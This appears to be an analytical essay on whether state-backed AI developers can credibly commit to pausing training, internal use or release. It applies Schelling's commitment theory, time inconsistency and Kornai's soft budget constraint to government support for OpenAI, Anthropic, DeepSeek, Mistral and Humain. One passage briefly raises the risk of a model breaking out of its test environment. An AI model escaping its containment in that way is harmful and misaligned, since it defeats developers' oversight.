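# Can a State-Backed AI Developer Credibly Commit to Pausing?

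## What would make a promise to pause believable?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing safety policies that set out the dangers they test for and the conditions under which they would pause. A pause is a halt, on safety grounds, to training a more capable model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. A company can sincerely intend to pause and still fail to convince anyone that it will. Meanwhile, governments have come to treat some of these companies as national assets, and investors may expect the state to rescue them if they run into trouble. A government with a stake in a company's success could make pausing easier or rule it out. Most of the concepts for analyzing this problem come from economic work on bargaining and government policy published between the 1950s and the 1970s.

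### Three kinds of pause

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. OpenAI's conditions for each kind of halt depended on how dangerous a model was. A model with "High" capabilities needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needed them during development. Some of these policies have since changed, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

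Use inside the company deserves its own category. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A developer can pause at any of these stages, but how much it gives up by pausing differs a good deal between them.

A training pause delays the next model and everything the company planned to build on it, while expensive computers stand idle or do less valuable work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research",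 but gave no figure. The new monitoring also continues after the halt, and OpenAI estimated that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run.

When a developer pauses internal use of a model, its own staff lose access to it. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, as it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Customers may not notice such a pause, and revenue continues. But if a developer relies on its newest model to write code and run experiments, losing access slows work on the next model, and a longer pause probably sets the developer back further.

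A developer that pauses releases loses sales and may lose customers to a competitor. Its research can continue, however, so this kind of pause is the least damaging for a company that worries mainly about its technical lead. The developer can also reduce the loss by releasing to selected partners first, as Axios reported of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A release pause cannot remove dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, because the developer could keep its promise and still continue training.

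### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep even when keeping it puts the maker at a disadvantage. The classic treatment is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits the book with turning game theorists' attention to how people bind themselves to threats and promises.

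*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the article that became the book's second chapter, gives an example of how binding works. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more if pressed. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and the seller can check it. But as Schelling also noticed, the seller can undo the arrangement by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet.

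Promises need the same kind of support as threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) observes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because the other side would have nothing to rely on. Schelling's examples of promises that lack this support include one made by a contractor with no assets to pay damages, which is worth little even though the law may be perfectly clear.

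A promise to pause is in one respect harder to sustain than a threat. Someone who makes a successful threat never has to carry it out, but if a model turns out to be dangerous, a promise to pause works only if the developer actually stops and accepts the resulting losses.

### Time inconsistency

The second idea, time inconsistency, explains why a promise can fail even when its maker is honest and far-sighted. The best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a version of the standard example. A government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that flood victims will get no help. People build there anyway. When the river floods, television shows the submerged houses, and the government pays full compensation. Paying may well be the right decision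 by then, because the houses exist and their owners are in distress. But people built there because everyone could foresee that the government would pay.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, introduced the flood plain example, though theirs concerned dams and levees rather than compensation. They also gave the general argument in a model with two periods. People make a choice x₁ in the first period (whether to build, say) and x₂ in the second. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does overall. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled, and picks the policy at which

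∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government able to bind itself beforehand would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term captures the effect of the expected policy on what people do in the first period. The late decision matches the binding one only if the term is zero, which requires either that people ignore future policy when they choose or that their first choice makes no difference to society. Neither is true on a flood plain. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model goes wrong because nothing makes it consider how its later decision shaped earlier expectations. They stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government takes the whole future into account each time it decides.

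Britain has actually made a narrower version of this vow. Flood Re, a scheme that helps households at risk of flooding to get insurance, excludes homes built since 2009. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February 2026 whether it was time for a review, the minister defended the exclusion as consistent with planning policy, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026). The government has therefore kept the exclusion for years, under some pressure. Yet new housing continues to go up in flood-prone areas, according to a Grantham Research Institute study covered in Insurance Business' *New-builds fall through the cracks as flood insurance gaps widen*. One plausible reason is that a vow works on people who expect to bear the loss, and the firms building the houses sell them to someone else.

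A developer that promises to pause gets much of the benefit early, since regulators may hold off and cautious researchers may be more willing to join. The hard part comes later, when a model meets the condition for stopping, and by then the developer already has those benefits. State backing adds a second promise with the same weakness. A government might announce that it will never rescue an AI developer, or that it will always let one stop, and then prefer to do otherwise when the time comes.

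### What counts as state backing

A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as a national interest, whoever owns it. State backing is any support that makes a company's failure less likely. Different forms of backing give the state different obligations and kinds of influence.

A state that owns some or all of a company's shares can vote on who runs the company and stands to lose what it invested, but ownership alone does not oblige it to pay the company's debts. An explicit guarantee creates that obligation through a law or contract. The text specifies which debts the state will cover and on what terms, and lenders can read it.

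An implicit guarantee is a rescue that no law promises but that investors and managers expect. The households on the flood plain had one, because they rightly expected the government to pay even though it had said it would not. Because the guarantee is unwritten, it has no set limits or conditions, and a government cannot easily cancel it with another announcement.

Dependence on state contracts is different because the government is a large customer that provides income but doesn't guarantee the company's survival. The government can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the threat is weak if it needs the product as much as the company needs the money.

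These forms often occur together, but they don't have to. A wholly private company may have a strong implicit guarantee, and a government may let a company it owns fail.

State guarantees matter because they change what a company has to lose. In a footnote, Schelling imagines two drivers competing for the right of way. The one who is visibly insured against everything has no incentive to avoid a crash, so the other must yield. A developer that expects the state to bear the consequences of an accident resembles the insured driver. But if it expects the state to cover the cost of stopping, it could have more incentive to stop.

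### Four tests

Four questions follow for any promise to pause:

1. Did the developer define the trigger in advance?
2. Will the developer still want to stop when a model meets the trigger?
3. Will the state allow it to stop?
4. Can outsiders see that it has stopped?

Schelling recommends triggers that leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". If the limits are vague, everyone who would suffer from enforcement has a reason to conclude that nobody has crossed them. AI developers' policies do poorly by this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing, and all scored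 below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

One reasonable defence of vagueness is that nobody knows exactly what a dangerous model will look like. Buol and Vaughan accept that discretion is valuable under uncertainty, and that people may believe a decision-maker who has discretion if that person is independent and has a record of following through. They also describe a compromise from banking. Since 1991 American law has required supervisors to act once a bank's capital falls below set levels, but has let them use their judgement above those levels. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI suggested instead requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Stopping would then be the default, which seems an improvement, although much would depend on who judges the documents.

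Whether the developer will still want to stop depends on penalties and reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own published policy, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A fine deters a company only if it expects to pay the fine itself, which is doubtful for a company with what economists call a soft budget constraint, meaning that it expects someone else to cover its losses. On reputation, Schelling suggests dividing a large commitment into small ones, so that keeping the first few makes the rest more believable. Short pauses could build credibility this way, but a two-week pause would not show that a developer would stop for a year.

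A state-backed developer may not fully control whether it keeps a promise to pause. The government may be able to release it from the promise. This was also the weak point in the house buyer's bet, where the third person could release the buyer. The government may also hold a state veto, meaning the power, in law or in practice, to stop a company from pausing or to make it resume. It can have this power without any statute if it is a customer or lender the company cannot do without.

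Some pauses are easier for outsiders to see than others. Customers notice when a product fails to appear, but training and internal use take place on the company's own systems, where outsiders must rely on its word or on inspectors. Schelling points out that many promises have this problem, such as a country's promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible". He suggests writing the bargain around something observable, even if it is not what anyone really cares about. For a training pause, that might be the electricity a data centre draws. A company could pause without anyone seeing it, but rivals who would stop only if it stopped would not know that it had.

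### The private developer as the standard of comparison

A developer with no state backing can also fail these tests, mainly because of its rivals and investors. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with competing labs, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. A developer that spends more than it earns also needs new funding, and investors who paid for growth may refuse to fund a company that has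 stopped growing, or may replace its managers.

The fair comparison for a state-backed developer is therefore a private developer with the same rivals and similar technology, not an ideal company that stops whenever it should. State backing might protect a company from investors who would punish a pause, or it might subject the company to a government that refuses to allow one. It could also make a pause easier to verify if officials have access that the public lacks, but foreign rivals would accept the officials' assurance only if they trusted that government.

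## How far do governments stand behind AI developers?

By early December 2026, no government had publicly promised to rescue a leading AI developer. Other government support for developers varies widely between countries. American companies benefit from federal contracts and from policies that make data centres cheaper and quicker to build, and the White House has considered taking shares in them. Elsewhere, the state has already invested in developers or tried to.

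| Developer | Country | Strongest state backing on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Policies that help the whole industry |
| OpenAI | United States | The same policies and federal contracts; it reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares |
| Mistral | France | A minority investment by the state's investment bank |
| DeepSeek | China | An investment by a state fund, under negotiation in June 2026 |
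| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Ownership by the sovereign wealth fund |

### Contracts, permits and power

Government contracts are the weakest of these forms of backing. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so contracts of that size do not decide whether a company survives. The government can also blacklist a supplier, as it had done twice to Anthropic by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX, which builds both AI models and rockets, is in a stronger position because the government needs its rockets whatever happens to its models.

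Help with data centres probably matters more, since computing is among a developer's largest costs. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centres, proposed financial support for large projects, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and help with sales abroad. The institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, considers these measures a bailout that has already begun.

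Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) make a similar case in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, using a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees its credit, while a covert one helps through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, which hides both the purpose and the beneficiary. They consider the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act a covert bailout. The Senate passed the bill in November 2026 and sent it to the House. It would write many of the AI industry's preferred energy policies into law and speed up data centre construction.

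"Bailout" seems too strong a word for most of this. Quicker permits help healthy companies as much as failing ones, and a developer that cannot pay its suppliers will fail with or without them. But two of the measures that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe are closer to a rescue. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, indicated that it was exempting some data-centre debt from important rules. This makes the debt easier to package and sell, so more investors would lose money in a crash and press for help. And on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Under such limits, a developer whose AI model caused an incident would pay a smaller share of the cost.

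### Loans and guarantees

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed a federal loan or loan guarantee. But in his July 2025 executive order on data-centre permits, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large projects, with options including loans and loan guarantees.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a federal "guarantee" could "drop the cost of the financing" for AI infrastructure and let the company borrow more, according to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*. Lenders charge interest partly to cover the risk that a borrower won't repay, so they charge less if the government promises to repay when the borrower doesn't. Friar also used the word "backstop", and appealed to AI's importance to the economy and to the American lead over China. She withdrew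 the remarks after a public outcry, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

The White House rejected the idea within days. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that others would replace any that failed. Freezenet's *US Government Rejects AI Industry Bailout Request, Bubble Continues to Raise Concerns* treated this as a plain refusal.

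Sacks's argument is good if a single developer fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if customers or investors lose confidence in AI generally, because the developers share suppliers and investors, and several could run short of money at once. A few weeks later, Sacks himself wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The two statements are consistent, since a government could let one company go bankrupt while protecting investment in the rest. But an official who wanted to rescue the industry could quote the second statement in support. As in the flood plain example, a government that sincerely rules out a rescue may still provide one in a crisis.

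### Shares

In August 2025 the US government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel, made under a law that subsidises chip factories, into a stake of roughly 10%. Intel needed the money and had little room to bargain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. The government has since acquired shares in miners and quantum computing companies. It often did so in exchange for federal money that was supposed to come without an ownership condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

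The first offer of a government stake in AI developers came from a company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. By mid-2026, officials were discussing a plan under which companies would give up shares voluntarily and the returns would serve a public purpose, perhaps a payment to every household. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much harsher measure, a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026).

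In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund modelled loosely on Alaska's, and other large developers might do the same. The Next Web described the offer as partly a hedge against a proposal like Sanders's. The plan may need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

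Anthropic's position is less clear than the headlines suggested. An unnamed person told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately reply. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "the government and the public needs to have a stake", in a clip posted by Rupar (2026). However, he gave this as his reason for supporting regulation and did not mention shares.

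Trump has kept open the option of the US government taking stakes in AI developers. He told *TIME* on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading developers. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He added that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. He has announced no stake in an AI developer since. In June, a Semafor journalist had predicted that the plan would likely come to nothing, but she also thought Trump would not give it up soon.

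If OpenAI did donate shares, the gift would not make the company safer from bankruptcy, because no money would flow into it. Intel, by contrast, received federal funds. Any backing would come from the way the stake changed the government's interests. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China that a government with shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest. It may hesitate to act against the company on safety or competition grounds, and the company may become too big to fail. I would expect the first effect to be modest at 5%, since officials have reasons to favour a leading developer even without shares. -->

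Much smaller holdings can give a government more power. US Steel gave the White House a single "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. That share lets the government veto the shutdown of production facilities. Deutscher found it unclear whether officials would ask AI developers for something similar. A golden share with the same terms could let the government veto pauses without having any money at risk.

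*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a more drastic route to the same position. To take control of an ordinary company worth $200 million, a government would have to seize just over half the shares and pay about $102 million for them. At Anthropic, voting power is separate from the right to profits. One special share lets a trust appoint most of the board, and another gives a company set up for the founders 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property, but Porcaro thinks the government might have to pay far less for these two shares than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list. He admits that the legal approach would be new, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave.

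### China, France and Saudi Arabia

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the state's semiconductor fund. In June 2026 it was reportedly completing talks to join DeepSeek's first round of outside funding. Zhang calls it naive to read this as a government choosing its national champion. In her account, the Chinese state manages innovation much as a large company manages a digital platform. Alibaba has invested in several Chinese AI developers, partly by giving them credit on its cloud service, which ties them to Alibaba. The state fund would similarly use its money to tie DeepSeek to Chinese suppliers. DeepSeek's models are free to download and widely used, so if they run best on Huawei's chips, more developers will want those chips.

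DeepSeek has moved this way. It adapted its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips, and in December 2026 it said that the newest Ascend chips were already handling substantial traffic for a later model, according to TechNode. Zhang's argument does not rule out a rescue, though. A government that wants a whole supply chain can replace one developer with another, but DeepSeek becomes harder to replace as more of the chain is built around it. A long pause at DeepSeek would also reduce demand for the chips the state is trying to promote.

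Mistral, the leading French developer, is mainly privately owned. When it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the shares. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took part. The state's financial exposure is therefore small, but Sacks's argument about replacements would be hard to apply to France, which has no second developer of comparable standing. Mistral could have a stronger implicit guarantee than OpenAI, though it is much smaller.

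Saudi Arabia went furthest in backing an AI developer. In May 2025 it launched Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, to build data centres and Arabic-language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. A promise by Humain to pause would in practice be a promise by the Saudi government. Humain does not build the world's most capable models, so its promise would currently matter less than one from an American or Chinese developer.

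### What a failure would cost the state

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives the best measure of how much other companies depend on a single developer. It listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, and excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue had grown roughly twelvefold in a year, so the burden may be lighter than that suggests. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth was slowing and the company had returned to an operating loss.

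The suppliers would take the first losses. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud service and $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amazon could probably absorb the loss of even a very large customer. The government would have more reason to worry if suppliers had borrowed heavily to build data centres for a developer that could no longer pay.

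Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November spread the risk further. The company sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press described as the largest initial public offering on record. About 60% of Americans own stock. Open Markets Institute calculated that in March 2026, before Anthropic listed, eight American technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Six of them developed large AI models or supplied companies that did. Even people who own no AI stocks would bear some of the risk of a downturn, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026).

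Open Markets nevertheless argues that a crash would not justify a bailout, because the collapse of technology companies would not spread through the financial system as bank failures do. This argument has some merit. When a bank fails, depositors may rush to withdraw money from healthy banks too, whereas a bankrupt developer would leave behind models and data centres that others could buy. The government could also help workers and households directly. But a frightened official would cite the institute's own figures on share ownership and debt in favour of a rescue. An implicit guarantee depends on whether people expect a rescue, so it could exist even if Open Markets is right that a bailout would be unjustified.

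### Who expects a rescue

Critics on both left and right expect a bailout. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that one was "arguably already underway". A column in the conservative outlet The Blaze recounts that when the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could afford $1.4 trillion in commitments, Altman replied that he would happily find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. The columnist concluded that Altman was counting on the federal government as the buyer of last resort. These critics have an interest in making a rescue sound likely, since they want voters to oppose it. Some of them also assume AI has no workable business model. Open Markets wrote in 2026 that generative AI companies had not found a way to profit, yet Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of that year before its loss in the third.

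There is also evidence against government backing. Sacks refused a bailout, and the companies have not asked for emergency money. Harikrishnan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* that economists also thought bailouts unlikely in late 2025.

In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, urged the newly elected Democratic majority in Congress to rule out public money for the AI industry under any circumstances. Its staff members Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that the Obama administration suffered for years because people believed it had saved the bankers and abandoned everyone else.

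A public pledge not to rescue an AI developer would make a rescue more embarrassing and might persuade some investors not to count on one. The bank rescues of 2008 suggest that such a pledge would not be enough to prevent a rescue in a severe crisis. Those rescues were unpopular with voters of both parties, but the US government still went from helping one investment bank to supporting Wall Street as a whole.

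### Do lenders expect one?

If lenders expected a rescue, they would charge AI developers less interest than the companies' finances justified. Rating agencies might also say they had raised a developer's credit rating because state support was likely, as they do for some banks. No published study appears to show such a discount for an AI developer, and no rating agency note appears to report such an increase. The Revolving Door Project cites an outlook from the rating agency Fitch for the third quarter of 2026, which lists a fall in AI markets as a major short-term risk. The outlook is evidence that a crash would be serious, but not that Fitch expects the state to prevent one.

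Friar's remark, however, is weak evidence that lenders were not confident of a rescue in November 2025. If they had been, a formal guarantee would have saved OpenAI little, and she would have had less reason to suggest it. Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of expected government support, because governments that rescue companies often protect lenders while shareholders lose most of their money. Data-centre bonds would be a better measure, particularly if their interest rates moved when officials promised or ruled out support.

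## How does the expectation of rescue change a firm's behaviour?

A company's managers may expect a rescue even if its lenders do not, and that expectation can change how they run the company years before it needs help. The Hungarian economist János Kornai built a theory on this point after observing that state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and never close. In 1976 he began to describe such firms as having a soft budget constraint.

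### Firms that lost money and never closed

Economists first used the term "budget constraint" mainly for households, and Kornai extended it to firms. A firm with a hard budget constraint must cover its losses itself or close. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) described how this constraint softens as the firm becomes more confident that another institution, typically a paternalistic state, will cover its losses.

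Officials could help a firm by paying a subsidy, waiving or postponing taxes, rescheduling a loan, or arranging a new one on easy terms. Stopping one kind of help would have achieved little while the others remained available.

The expectation of rescue changed how firms responded to prices. If the price of steel doubles, a firm with a hard budget constraint has to use less steel, find a substitute or charge its customers more. A firm with a soft budget constraint can order as much steel as before and let the state cover the difference. Kornai also argued that soft constraints raise firms' demand for inputs. A manager who benefits from a larger factory has little reason to stop ordering machines if the firm will survive whether or not the factory pays for itself.

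Shortages of consumer goods were common to almost all centrally planned economies, and firms' demand for inputs probably contributed to them. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes the economist Yingyi Qian's finding that shortages can also impose some discipline, because extra money doesn't help a manager who cannot buy the materials to finish a bad project. Consumers suffer from the shortage, but they may still gain overall if it discourages enough bad projects.

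In a later study, also titled *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) argues that firms develop a soft budget constraint once they come to count on being rescued, and that a single rescue is not enough to create one. A firm that has never been bailed out could therefore have a soft constraint if it expects a rescue, and a firm that has been bailed out could have a fairly hard one if its managers believe that bailout was the last.

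### Why the funder pays

Kornai's account does not explain why a funder who dislikes paying for losses would pay, when it could presumably refuse. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines the problem as a funder's inability to keep a firm to a fixed budget. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) gives the best-known explanation for this inability, in which even a funder that wants only profit pays for a firm's losses.

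In a simple example, managers bring projects to a bank. A good project costs 10 and soon returns 13. A bad project also costs 10, but returns nothing unless the bank spends another 10, in which case it returns 14. Managers know which kind of project they have, but the bank finds out only after it has lent the first 10.

The bank has all the bargaining power, so it takes everything the project earns. Managers gain only what the bank cannot collect, such as perks, experience and reputation. Suppose a manager values these at 2 if the project is completed. If the bank stops the project halfway, the manager has worked for nothing and loses 1.

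| Outcome | Bank | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | +3 | +2 |
| Bad project, stopped halfway | −10 | −1 |
| Bad project, finished | −6 | +2 |

When the bank discovers that a project is bad, it has already spent 10 that it cannot recover. It loses that 10 if it stops, but only 6 overall if it spends another 10 to finish and receives 14. Finishing leaves it 4 better off, so it pays, even though it would never have knowingly started a project that costs 20 and returns 14.

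A manager with a bad project applies for the loan because he expects the bank to fund the project to completion, which is worth 2 to him. The bank could announce beforehand that it will never pay for a second stage, but the manager knows the bank will be 4 better off if it breaks its word. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the bank and the manager can renegotiate a written contract, so a contract would not help either. Once the first 10 is spent, both sides gain from renegotiating.

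A believable refusal would have kept bad projects away. A manager who knew that the bank would stop his bad project would expect to lose 1 and would not apply, so the bank would never have to carry out its threat. If 80 of 100 managers have good projects, a bank that can make such a threat lends only to those 80 and earns 240. Without a believable threat, it lends to all 100, loses 6 on each of the 20 bad projects, and earns only 120. If fewer than two thirds of the projects were good, lending to everyone would lose money, so the bank would do better to lend to nobody, and even the good projects would go unfunded.

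The result depends on two assumptions. First, managers must lose something when the bank stops a project, or the threat of stopping it won't deter them. Second, finishing a project must be worth more than finishing it costs. If a finished project returned only 9, the bank would refuse to spend another 10 on it, and managers would expect it to refuse.

### One funder or many

Dewatripont and Maskin's main result is that several small funders can refuse further funding more easily than one large funder. Suppose the original bank has only 10 to lend. A manager with a bad project must then ask a new bank for the other 10. Finishing the project still seems to gain 4, so the new bank might be expected to lend.

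The project's value depends on how well the original bank has supervised it, which the new bank cannot observe. Suppose a finished project sells for 19 if it succeeds and for nothing if it fails. Supervision costs 5 and makes success certain, while an unsupervised project succeeds half the time. A single large bank will supervise because it keeps the whole 19, which leaves it with 14 after the cost of supervision, as in the example above.

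With two banks, the new bank needs its 10 back, which leaves at most 9 for the original bank. If the original bank supervises, it ends up with 4. If it doesn't, it has an even chance of receiving 9, which is worth 4.5 on average, so it doesn't supervise. The new bank anticipates this and refuses to lend, because an unsupervised project is worth 9.5 on average, less than the 10 it would have to lend. The manager anticipates the refusal and never proposes the project.

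The general condition is short. Let Π* be the value of a finished project under one funder, after the cost of supervision, and Π** its value under two. If finishing costs c, splitting the funding deters bad projects when

Π* > c > Π**.

In the example, c is 10, which lies between the two values, 14 and 9.5. Bad projects get money under both arrangements if both values are above c, and under neither if both are below it.

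A rescue is also harder to negotiate when two creditors must agree on new terms than when one can decide alone. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu in which each funder holds private information about how best to continue. Because the funders' interests conflict, they cannot share this information honestly, and abandoning the project may be better than choosing a plan at random. Funders who expect this can arrange in advance to be unable to agree on a rescue.

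"Small" here means short of spare cash, so even a very large bank is small if it has already lent out all its money. A state is the extreme opposite, since it can print money to refinance a project, as Dewatripont and Maskin point out. If managers expect the state to pay when the lenders won't, they in effect still have one large funder, so splitting the company's debt among many lenders should do little to harden its budget constraint.

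A funder may also refuse a rescue because it has a better use for the money. If a new project costs 10 and returns 15, the funder gains 5 by starting it and only 4 by finishing the bad one. Maskin and Xu describe a model of this kind by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland. It may explain why soft constraints are less common in advanced market economies, where good new projects are easier to find. David Sacks made a similar argument when he said that other American AI developers would replace any that failed.

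Lenders who impose hard constraints turn away bad projects, but they may also turn away slow ones that would eventually be very profitable. Dewatripont and Maskin add such a project to their model and find two stable outcomes. In one, banks stay small and able managers choose quick projects with modest returns. In the other, banks are large and finance lucrative slow projects along with some bad ones. The second outcome can be better for everyone. They suggest that it resembles German and Japanese finance and that the first resembles British and American finance, though they call the model highly stylised. AI fits this comparison poorly, since American developers have raised enormous sums from private investors for work that may take years to pay off.

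A state that cannot stop bad projects midway has to try to identify them beforehand. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu used this to explain why centrally planned economies were poor at innovation. In their model, nobody knows what a research project will cost until the first stage is over. An innovator who then learns that his project is too expensive gives up if he expects private funders to refuse more money, but keeps quiet and carries on if he expects the state to pay. The state therefore relies on committees and experts to screen projects before they start, which works best when people already understand the science. Soviet aerospace did much better than Soviet computing, as the model would predict, though the two industries surely differed in other ways. The most advanced AI seems closer to early computing, because developers often cannot tell what a new model will be able to do until they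 have trained it.

### Other reasons for a rescue

A funder may rescue a firm for reasons other than recovering its own money. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the possible causes of rescue, including politics, paternalism and fear of damage to the wider economy.

In the political explanation, which Maskin and Xu trace to 1994 work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, a government rescues a firm when its failure would do politicians too much harm. Voters may expect full employment, many failures at once may cause unrest, or the firm's managers may have done the politicians favours.

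Suppose finishing a bad project costs 10 and returns only 9. A bank would refuse, but a government that valued the jobs at 3 would pay, because it would count 12 in benefits. Even a government with no selfish motives, if it cares about everyone the project affects, will finish more bad projects than a bank that cares only about profit, and managers will know it.

Kornai put more weight on paternalism, meaning that officials protect the firms under them and refuse to let them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that other causes were stronger than officials' solidarity with the firms they supervised. If paternalism were the main cause, a reformer could expect tougher officials to harden the budget constraint. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, caring more about profit would not be enough to harden it, because the bank already cares only about profit.

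Public ownership may be a separate cause of rescues. David Li, whose model Maskin and Xu summarise, assumes that a private bank decides alone whether to refinance a project, while under public ownership the bank and the firm decide jointly. If either can approve refinancing alone, the firm's managers can approve their own rescue, and the project may continue even when the bank would rather stop it.

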